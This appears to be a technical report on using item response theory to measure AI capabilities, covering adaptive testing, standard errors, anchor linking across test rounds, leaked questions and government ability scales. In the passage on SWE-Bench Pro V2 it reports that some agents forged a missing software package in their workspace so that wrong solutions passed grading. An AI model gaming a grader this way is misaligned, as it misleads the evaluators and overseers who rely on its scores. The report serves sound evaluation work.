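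A scaffold's effect on the score depends on the model, so evaluators cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed bonus. Among Bulut's overlapping runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent built by the company EPAM. GPT-4o got only 26% with the same agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

A fixed reference scaffold is a practical basis for comparing models. Bulut estimated the model part of ability for 25 models without using any runs from Terminus 2, the reference scaffold of Terminal-Bench. These estimates correlated at 0.95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2, so the ranking of models depends little on which scaffold is the reference. The estimated level of ability does depend on the scaffold, and a plain one may understate what a model can do with better tools. When a decision depends on the level of ability, the evaluator should also test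 the model in the strongest scaffold available and report that estimate separately.

### From answers to a standard error

A test gives only a sample of a model's behavior, so the ability estimate has a random error. Its expected size follows from the response model. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood, which measures how well an ability θ fits that answer, is

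y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Under the Rasch model, the slope of this expression with respect to θ is y − p. As θ rises, the slope falls at the rate p(1 − p). A fast fall means a sharply curved likelihood, so only a narrow range of abilities fits the answer well. This rate is the Fisher information of the question:

I = p(1 − p)

For independent answers, the log-likelihoods add up and so does the information. In a reasonably long test, the variance of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the total information, so the standard error is

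SE = 1/√ΣI.

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. Its information is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a question that the model passes 90% of the time. A standard error of 0.2 logits requires total information of 1/0.2² = 25, which takes 25/0.25 = 100 questions with a 50% pass rate or 25/0.09, about 278, with a 90% pass rate.

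| Chance of success | Ability minus difficulty | Information per question | Questions for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.197 | 128 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 2,526 |

Questions that are too hard for a model lose information in the same way as questions that are too easy. A mismatch of one logit between difficulty and ability loses little, but a test that the model almost always passes provides very little information about its ability.

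With a standard error of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 logits to either side, so an estimate of 1.0 is consistent with abilities from 0.6 to 1.4. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Under the two-parameter model, each question contributes a²p(1 − p) of information, so 25 questions with a discrimination of 2 could replace the 100 in the first row, provided the discriminations are correct.

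Liu and colleagues show how the error grows as models become too capable for a benchmark. They fitted a two-parameter model to SWE-bench Verified and found total information of 278 for a typical system and 118 for one in the top ten, which gives standard errors of 0.060 and 0.092. Bulut reports a typical standard error of 0.14 for runs on the same benchmark, probably because the units differ. The median discrimination in his own two-parameter fit was 2.3, so one unit on that kind of scale equals about 2.3 Rasch logits, and 2.3 × 0.06 is about 0.14. A standard error is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also names the response model.

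### Choosing each question from the answers so far

The evaluator does not know the model's ability beforehand and so cannot pick the most informative questions in advance. Adaptive testing solves this by updating the estimate after every answer. Versions differ in detail, but they follow the same steps:

1. Start with a provisional ability, usually the average of the models used for calibration.
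2. Calculate the information of each unused question at the current estimate and choose the question with the most. Under the Rasch model, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
3. Give the question to the model under the fixed conditions and score the answer.
4. Find the ability that best fits all the answers so far.
5. Calculate the standard error. Stop if it is below the target or the budget has run out, and otherwise return to step 2.

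After a single right answer, the best-fitting ability would be infinite. Evaluators avoid this with a prior, such as the assumption that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This prior contributes as much information as four questions that the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Suppose the first question has a difficulty of 0 and the model answers correctly. The estimate rises to 0.4, so the next question has a difficulty of 0.4. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate falls to about 0.07, with a standard error of 0.82. The estimate changes less as answers accumulate.

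An evaluator testing an updated model can save a few questions by starting from the previous version's estimated ability. But a narrow prior around that value would pull the new estimate towards it and could hide a real change.

Some models need more questions than others to meet the stopping rule. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested successive versions of one model during its training and stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighboring models on a leaderboard. The tests needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

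Always choosing the most informative question makes it harder for an overseer to keep the question bank secret. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that adaptive tests reuse their best questions, and that examiners limit how often each one appears. In Hofmann and colleagues' work, every test began with the same question. A simple remedy is to choose at random among questions within one logit of the current estimate. If their difficulties are evenly spread, this loses about 8% of the information, so the test would need 109 questions instead of 100.

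Adaptive tests can also be slow, because the evaluator has to score each answer before choosing the next question. Forty agent tasks with a limit of 50 minutes each could take 33 hours in sequence, whereas the tasks in a fixed test can all run at once. Choosing questions in batches of five or ten is a reasonable compromise.

### What adaptive tests have achieved

Truong and colleagues simulated 200 test takers and gave them either random or adaptive tests. They measured success by reliability, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared standard error to the variance of the ability estimates. To reach a reliability of 95%, adaptive tests needed 53% fewer questions than random ones on average, and 86% fewer in the best case. An adaptive test with a much smaller question bank did not reach 95% with the same number of questions.

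The simulated test takers answered exactly as the Rasch model predicts, so the simulation shows the savings evaluators can expect if the model is right but does not test whether it is. The reported result on a safety benchmark, 95% reliability from an adaptive test with 31 questions, also looks too good. Under the Rasch model, 31 questions can supply at most 7.75 units of information. With abilities spread as in the simulation, that corresponds to a reliability of about 89%, and reaching 95% would take at least 76 questions.

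Using real answers, Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks with 102 models and then tested successive versions of six other models during training. To check validity, they compared models' ranks on one benchmark with their ranks on another benchmark of the same ability. The table gives the average difference in rank, so lower is better.

| Questions per benchmark | Percentage correct, random questions | Ability estimate, random questions | Ability estimate, adaptive questions |
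|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

In tests of 50 or more questions, most of the improvement in validity came from replacing percentages with ability estimates. Choosing questions adaptively helped more with stability. With 100 questions, it cut the fluctuation between successive versions by about two-thirds, while ability estimates from random questions fluctuated almost as much as percentages did. Adaptive tests also mostly avoided questions with wrong answer keys, probably because such questions distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models. In 100-question tests on MMLU, such a question appeared in about 1 in 100 adaptive tests but in most random ones.

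These were mainly models of about 7 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the results may not carry over to finished frontier models. Hofmann and colleagues also warn about models stronger than every model in the calibration. All questions that no calibration model solved receive the same maximum difficulty, and an adaptive test of a very strong model soon has only these questions left.

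For coding agents, Bulut replayed adaptive tests on recorded runs that he had left out of the calibration. Abilities estimated from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500 tasks, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks. The predicted score differed from the real one by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the plain percentage on 25 random tasks.

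A test can reach a correlation of 0.98 and still measure each run imprecisely, because the runs varied widely in ability. Their standard deviation was about 1.8 logits, so even a crude test would put most of them in the right order. Twenty-five tasks can supply at most 6.25 units of information, so the standard error is at least 0.4 logits. That is precise enough to place a model roughly on a leaderboard, but not to make a decision about a model near a threshold.

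*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports the most mixed results. About ten adaptive questions estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions, and reduced the cost of each benchmark by 97% to 99%. With 25 questions, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. By 50 questions, random subsets did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, adaptive tests kept their advantage for longer, and random subsets needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptive ones.

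The study measured success by how well a short test predicted the full benchmark score. A random subset is a fair sample of the benchmark, so its error keeps shrinking as questions are added. An adaptive test favors questions that seem to discriminate well, and these may not be typical of the benchmark. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when questions are expensive and the evaluator can run only a few dozen. If the evaluator can run several hundred, a random selection balanced by difficulty is simpler and probably about as good.

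### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 200 questions. An evaluator might want to know its benchmark accuracy, which is how well it does on exactly those questions, or its generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, uses these terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

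Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model may answer the same questions differently next time. If its answers never changed, a single run would measure benchmark accuracy exactly. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another 200 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder for the model. The error in generalized accuracy is therefore larger, and repeating the same questions cannot eliminate it.

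For example, let the model have a 95% chance of success on half of the questions and a 25% chance on the other half. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Test | Error for the questions asked | Error for all such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run each | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 200 questions, ten runs each | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 questions, one run each | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The second and third tests use about the same resources, but adding new questions reduces the error in generalized accuracy (accuracy across all such questions) far more than repeating runs does. The usual formula for the standard error of an average gives 3.5 points for the first test, which is correct for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

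NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An overseer usually needs generalized accuracy, because a rule about hacking ability concerns hacking in general rather than the 200 tasks in one test.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a family of regressions that can give each AI model and each question its own effect. The Rasch model belongs to this family if the question difficulties are treated as random draws from a distribution. In an evaluation of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averages. The gain depends on additional assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. No statistical method can make up for a question bank that leaves out an important kind of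 question.

An evaluator can use the same method to decide whether to add questions or runs. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. They answered each penguin question more consistently across runs, but their success varied more between questions in that set. Extra runs would therefore help more with the fallacy tasks, while extra questions would help more with the penguin tasks.

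### Errors that the simple formula leaves out

The formula 1/√ΣI accounts only for chance in individual answers and assumes that everything else is correct. It also treats answers as independent, but repeated runs of the same question usually aren't. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly and the evaluator asks each one ten times, treating the 200 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.14. But if the model always repeats its first answer, the extra runs add no information and the standard error is 0.45. Jo and Wilson's adaptive test has a similar weakness, because it counts twenty rewordings of a question as twenty times the information. This overstates the information if a model that fails one wording tends to fail the others.

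Repeated runs are still useful because a single run cannot show how consistent a model is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 frontier models in which researchers ran each task five times. The same agent often got different results under identical conditions. One model that solves 70% of tasks may therefore fail the same tasks every time, while another with the same score fails different ones on each run.

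Evaluators can analyze repeated runs without counting them as new questions. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute that treats runs as nested within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. Each level has its own variance, and evaluators can add terms for test conditions such as the scaffold. The method works with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which matters when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. But with so few results, the estimates depend more on the prior the evaluator chooses.

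Grading errors do not average out if they all go in one direction. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions, a model that really solves 90% of the tasks scores 85.5%. Its estimated ability is then 0.42 logits too low, assuming the tasks are equally hard and their difficulties are correct. For a model that solves half of the tasks, the estimate is only 0.1 logits too low. Such errors make strong models look closer to weak ones than they are, and a longer test would reduce the stated error without removing this bias.

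Such errors are common in agent tests. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults, and the developers repaired or discarded 480 of the original 731 tasks. Many faults caused correct solutions to fail, for instance because the tests checked for something missing from the instructions. Other faults let wrong solutions pass. Some agents forged a missing software package in their own workspace, so the developers now grade each solution in a clean copy of the environment. Evaluators can find many of these faults by reading the failures of the strongest models, since the grader may be faulty when a strong model fails an easy task.

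Independent errors in question difficulty mostly cancel out in a long test, but overestimated discrimination does not. The problem can be worst in an adaptive test, which selects the questions with the highest estimated discrimination. With overestimates as large as those in the split-half tests, a reported standard error of 0.2 would correspond to a true one of 0.26 to 0.30.

The largest error may come from applying the result to a scaffold the evaluator did not test. In Bulut's Terminal-Bench data, the scaffold and pairing parts of ability have variances of 0.22 and 0.10, which together give a standard deviation of 0.57 logits.

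| Source of error | Size in logits | Do more questions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in 100 answers with even chances | 0.20 | Yes |
| Independent errors of 0.37 in the difficulties | 0.04 | Yes |
| Use in an untested scaffold | 0.57 | No |
| Grader that rejects 5% of correct solutions, for a model that solves 90% | 0.42 too low | No |

Random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the first three total about 0.6 logits. Asking four times as many questions would reduce this only to 0.58. Testing the model in the scaffold that people will use would remove most of the third error and reduce the total to little more than 0.2.

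## Keeping the scale the same from one test round to the next

An overseer who compares a result from March with one from October may be comparing numbers on different scales. The zero point of an ability scale is arbitrary, and each calibration sets its own, usually at the average ability of its models. The standard error does not account for this difference, because it describes only the uncertainty within one round of testing.

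That convention can hide progress. If the models tested in October are one logit more able on average than those tested in March, and evaluators calibrate from scratch, the average is still 0. An unchanged model's estimate drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and a threshold that the overseer set at 1.5 in March now lets through models one logit more able than intended.

Under the two-parameter model, the size of the unit is arbitrary too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that multiplying every discrimination by some factor and dividing every ability and difficulty by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged. A factor of 2 would halve every gap in ability between models.

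### Linking two rounds with anchor questions

Evaluators usually fix this by putting some of the same questions, called anchor questions, in both rounds. The wording of these questions has not changed, so their difficulty should not have changed either, and any difference between their average difficulties comes from the two scales having different zero points. If 20 anchor questions have an average difficulty of 0.20 on the old scale and −0.30 on the new one, evaluators add 0.50 to every ability and difficulty in the new round. A model at 1.1 on the new scale is then at 1.6 on the old one.

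This shift also has an error. If 30 models in each round each have a 50% chance of answering each anchor correctly, the standard error of each difficulty estimate is 0.37. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.52, and the average difference over 20 anchors has a standard error of 0.12. Every model in the round shares this error, so it can look like general progress or decline, and giving a model more questions does not reduce it. Using 100 anchors would reduce it to about 0.05.

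*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes how to include the linking error in the final results. Evaluators calibrate each period separately and draw many plausible sets of question properties. They calculate a link for each set and apply it to every question in the set, so the spread of the linked values reflects the uncertainty of the link. Anchors with more answers get more weight. The method adjusts both the unit and the zero point of the scale.

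Another approach is to keep the old anchors' properties fixed and estimate only those of the new questions. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tested this in *Growing Pains* with about 400 models on two collections of benchmarks. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. Re-estimating everything at each step was about equally accurate, but it took more computation as the collection grew and changed the earlier ability estimates. Anchors that represented the whole range of questions worked much better than the most discriminating ones. On one collection, the results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with about 100.

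Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order, so their experiment did not test what happens when anchor questions leak between rounds. Fixing the difficulty of a leaked question is risky because every memorized answer then counts as evidence of ability.

### What leaked anchors do to the estimates

Suppose 5 of the 20 anchors have entered training data by October and seem 2 logits easier than they should. This lowers the average estimated difficulty of all 20 by 5 × 2 / 20 = 0.5 logits.

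| Anchors | Old average | New average | Amount added | A model at 1.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intact | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Five leaked | 0.20 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 2.1 |

Every new model is now overstated by about 0.5 logits, including any model whose developer never saw the leaked questions.

Evaluators can often catch this by looking at the anchors one by one. Fifteen have shifted by about 0.5 and five by about 2.5, so the median shift is still close to 0.5. Evaluators can use the median, or drop the five outliers and recalculate the average. Neither method works if most of the anchors have leaked. If all of them have become 2 logits easier, the results look the same as if every model had become 2 logits more able.

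Evaluators can check for a leak by retesting old open-weight models. Their weights are frozen, so they cannot have learned the leaked questions since March, and their ability is the same in both rounds. If a group of them averages 0.40 in March and −0.10 in October, the correct shift is 0.50. A shift of 1.00 from the anchors would be strong evidence of a leak. Evaluators need to run the old models with the same software and settings as in March, and the October test needs enough questions that have not leaked.

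*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrated parts of a benchmark separately and linked them through common models, which was possible because every model had answered every question. Examiners can rarely arrange this with people, who also learn between tests. Frozen models stay the same, but they eventually become too weak for linking because they fail nearly all the questions that suit newer models. An overseer should add newer open-weight models to the linking group while the old ones still give useful results.

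### Finding questions that behave differently for some models

A leaked question is one case of differential item functioning (DIF), in which test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting the same question right. Truong and colleagues expect DIF to matter more for AI than for people, because models differ in architecture, training data and training methods.

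The Mantel-Haenszel test, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes for human candidates, compares groups among test takers with similar total scores. Suppose evaluators suspect that a question leaked last year and have answers from 80 older and 40 newer models:

| Total score | Older models, right / wrong | Newer models, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 10 / 30 | 12 / 8 |
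| Upper half | 30 / 10 | 18 / 2 |

The test combines the rows into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

A and B are the older models' right and wrong answers, C and D are the newer models', and N is the number of models in the row. N is 60 in both rows, so it cancels out, and α is (10 × 8 + 30 × 2) / (30 × 12 + 10 × 18), or about 0.26. The older models' odds of success are therefore about a quarter of the newer models'. The logarithm of 0.26 is −1.35, so the question is about 1.35 logits easier for the newer models. Real tests use narrower score bands, because the newer models within a wide band may be more able than the older ones.

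Small leaks of test questions are hard to detect by comparing a question's difficulty between two groups of models. With 30 models in each group, the difference has to be about one logit to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Evaluators who test 100 questions that are equally difficult for both groups should also expect about five false alarms at that level.

Evaluators also need a common scale to find faulty questions, but they need sound questions to build that scale. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied this problem by simulating safety prompts, some of which differed in difficulty between languages. It used a statistical test to choose 40 anchors before any common scale existed. When the simulation matched the mix of positive and negative differences in the real data, the test remained good at separating sound prompts from faulty ones. But as the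 share of faulty prompts in the bank grew, more of them became anchors, because 40 anchors still had to come from a bank with fewer sound prompts. The study treats differences that all go in one direction as the worst case for linking, and leaks usually cause such differences because they make questions easier.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. An overseer could likewise choose the questions whose ranking varies least between test rounds, but this would miss a leak that affected all the questions equally, because their ranking would stay the same.

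Fine-tuning on a narrow subject should also produce DIF. For example, suppose a model with an ability of 0 takes a test of 100 questions of difficulty 0, 20 of them about virology. If fine-tuning raises only the model's virology ability, to 1.5, its overall estimate rises to about 0.26. The virology questions then seem about 1.2 logits easier for this model than for others with the same estimate, and the rest seem about 0.26 logits harder. This follows from the response model, but published studies do not appear to have tested it directly on narrowly fine-tuned models.

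DIF alone does not show whether such a model learned virology or memorized the test. Evaluators can find out by giving it new virology questions. If it does equally well on them, the gain is real, and evaluators need a separate virology scale to measure it. If it falls back to its old level, the original questions have leaked to it. In either case, evaluators should leave the model out when they calibrate the anchors.

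### Saturation and the replacement of questions

Even secret questions become less useful as models improve, because an anchor that nearly every model passes does little to link one round's scale to the next. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which uses fixed anchors to place newly generated questions on a scale, warns that ability estimates become imprecise for models outside the range of the original panel.

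*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

The count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions on which the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index is 0.78 with their method, which counts as high saturation, but almost 0 with the full number. When they tried the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order of the benchmarks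 changed little. They also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly due to the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

Evaluators should replace questions gradually, so that each round shares anchors with the one before. They could use anchor sets A and B in the first round, B and C in the second, and C and D in the third. Each set after the first appears only twice, which limits its exposure. However, linking errors accumulate. If each link has an independent error of 0.12, the error after nine links is 0.36. Evaluators can keep a few original anchors in reserve to check the whole chain from time to time.

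Adaptive exams for people limit each question's exposure, or how often it is given, by sometimes skipping it when it is selected. If an exam would select a question for 60% of candidates and the limit is 15%, it gives the question only a quarter of the times it is selected. For hosted models, evaluators should count exposure by provider as well as by test, because a provider that logs a question once can use it to train all its later models. With a bank of 2,000 questions and 100 per test, evaluators can test one provider's models 20 times before they have to repeat a question.

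### Secret banks and outside scrutiny

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, a benchmark has to be public enough for people to adopt it but private enough that developers can't game it. The case for keeping the questions private is strong when a decision depends on the result, because a provider could otherwise train on them.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones and warned against relying on secrecy alone. But their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit. Saturation is also different from leakage, since even a perfectly secret test will saturate once models are good enough to pass it.

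Secrecy makes faulty questions harder to find. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, were faulty, and that removing them moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among 11 models. Outsiders could check those questions because they were public. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, had an error rate of 43% in the three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

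Organizations that run secure exams for people publish their specifications and evidence of validity but keep the questions and answer keys secret. An overseer of AI could go further and publish each question once it is no longer needed, along with models' answers to it. Outsiders could then check past decisions without weakening current tests. Experts bound by confidentiality could inspect the questions still in use, and a provider that disputes a result could ask them to review the questions its model failed. This would be a better basis for regulatory decisions than a permanently secret question bank or a public one that developers can train on, although the public would not have full access.

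### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins old and new benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a prominent attempt to put many years of results on one scale. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, from older tests such as MMLU to recent agent tasks. It applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to discrimination. No model has to take every benchmark, because shared models link the benchmarks. For example, if some models have taken an old benchmark A and a newer benchmark B, and others have taken B and C, all three can be placed on one scale.

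A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can distinguish. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The ECI also needs a zero point and a unit. The 2025 version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixed the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The current version fits the data on a provisional scale, then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If those two models have provisional values of 1.8 and 2.6, a model at 2.4 gets 130 + 20 × 0.6/0.8 = 145.

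These two models have no stated uncertainty because their positions define the scale. Any error in their estimates shifts the scores of all the other models instead. If new results raised GPT-5's provisional value to 2.7, the model at 2.4 would fall from 145 to about 143, even with no new results of its own. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that scores can shift slightly for models whose own data have not changed, and that Epoch may revisit the two fixed points. To use the index for a legal threshold, an overseer would have to freeze one version or state how to convert old values into new ones.

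Epoch rescales scores from the old, uncorrected version of FrontierMath. That version had a 43% error rate, so the highest possible score was 57%, and a score of 40% counts as 40/57, or about 70%. If a model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the new one in its index.

The index has other limits as a regulatory scale. For each benchmark, Epoch uses a model's highest score across different settings. This suits Epoch's aim of measuring the upper end of capability, but it mixes test conditions. The index also uses average scores on whole benchmarks, so it cannot identify leaked questions. Training on a benchmark can raise a model's estimated capability. The index may also overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks at first, because few models have scored well on them.

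Epoch also publishes indices for particular domains, but these take their scale from the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they all rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show long-term progress within a domain. They can still show, for example, that a model is unusually strong in mathematics for its general level. An overseer who wants to track hacking ability over years needs a set of anchor questions about hacking.

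### What audits find wrong with such joins

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public measures of AI progress, including the time horizon from the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half of the time. Costa compared the results of seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the measure. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a system with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one.

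Adding a constant cannot correct a change like this, because the unit has changed as well as the zero point. On an ability scale with the same slope, a gap of 1 logit in March would become 1.2 in October, and the stronger model's lead would seem to have grown by 0.2. But the evidence comes from only seven systems, and the interval barely excludes a slope of 1.

Whether two tests seem to match can also depend on how scores are expressed. When Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 with scores in logits but 1.31 with plain percentages. Logits suit scores that cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but a slope near 1 doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability, since MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options.

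Both comparisons were too small to reliably detect a slope error of less than about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% error would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results came from one METR program. These results provide less evidence than 52 independent measurements would, because any systematic error in the program would affect them all.

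A link between test rounds may be good enough to show the direction of a difference but not its size. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the ECI to study the models that academic papers evaluate, repeated its analysis on two other capability scales, and its main result had the same direction on both. Detecting a change in the pace of progress is harder. In simulations with no acceleration, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

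### Records that make a later comparison possible

Two scores for the same model can differ because of the software that ran the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model with published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8%. If all the questions were equally hard, the gap would be about 0.6 logits. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model had become much worse.

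Every Eval Ever is a shared format for evaluation results, with a public database of results for more than 22,000 model entries. Each record has up to five parts:

- who ran the evaluation, and whether they were the developer or an independent party
- which model they tested, and through which provider or software
- settings such as temperature and the number of samples
- the scores, what they mean and how uncertain they are
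- optionally, the answer to each question, with tool calls and logs for agents

Nobody can edit a record once it is in the database, so contributors fix mistakes by adding a correction or a retraction. The database therefore keeps both LLaMA scores and shows that they were produced with different software. The format requires few fields so that old results can be included, but this means a valid record may leave out settings that an overseer needs. An overseer should require the settings and individual answers for its own tests.

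The format describes test runs, so an overseer also has to keep records of the calibration and the links:

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every version of each question and its scoring rule, including retired ones | Checking that an anchor has not changed |
| Each model's answer to each question | Recalculating difficulties and testing for DIF |
| Difficulties, standard errors, the calibration models and the software | Repeating the calibration |
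| The anchors used or dropped, the size of the shift and its error | Converting results between rounds |
| Which providers received which questions, and when | Tracing a possible leak |
| Weights and software for the frozen reference models | Testing the same models again |

The individual answers matter most when someone discovers a leak late. If evaluators learn in 2028 that five anchors had leaked by 2026, they can drop those anchors and recalculate every result since 2026, as long as they kept the answers. With only the ability estimates, they can't tell how much the leak changed each one.

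## How the US government's testing centre estimates ability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published the fullest example of a government using ability estimates. It compares American and Chinese models, and since May 2026 it has used a Rasch model to place them on one scale. NIST now describes the center under a new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the reports discussed here use the old one.

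CAISI's earlier reports gave only benchmark scores. One from December 2025 compared Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with several other models on eight benchmarks (CAISI, 2025). Kimi beat Anthropic's Opus 4 by 18 percentage points on one mathematics test and lost to it by 16 on one hacking test. Readers had to decide how much weight to give each result.

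### The points scale

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It chose this version for its simplicity and because it predicted results well. CAISI reports ability in points, and 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If S is a model's score and D is a task's difficulty in points, the chance of success is

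p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − S)/400)).

This is the Rasch formula in different units, with one logit equal to about 174 points. Chess ratings use the same units, which is why CAISI calls its scores "Elo", although it rates models against tasks rather than against each other.

| Model | Score and 95% interval | Chance on a task of difficulty 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 50% |
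| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 19% |

The figures after the ± are 95% intervals, so DeepSeek's standard error is about 14 points, or 0.08 logits.

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. The gap in benchmark scores looks much smaller. On the hacking benchmark, for instance, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and DeepSeek 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds were only about 5 times as high. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose two models are 460 points apart, and the weaker one passes 88% of the easy half of the tasks and 2% of the hard half. The stronger model then passes 99% and 22%. Their overall scores are 61% and 45%, so their overall odds differ by a factor of less than 2, even though their odds on each task differ by a factor of 14.

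DeepSeek's lead of 51 points over GPT-5.4 mini is less certain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of 27 points and a 95% interval from −3 to 105. CAISI also had technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini on the abstract reasoning benchmark and lists no score for it there. GPT-5.4 mini's estimate therefore seems to come from four domains and DeepSeek's from five, so the two are comparable only if one ability explains results in all five.

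### Why DeepSeek's own benchmarks gave a different answer

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released roughly two months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro's scores on the current benchmarks show where the disagreement comes from.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
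| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
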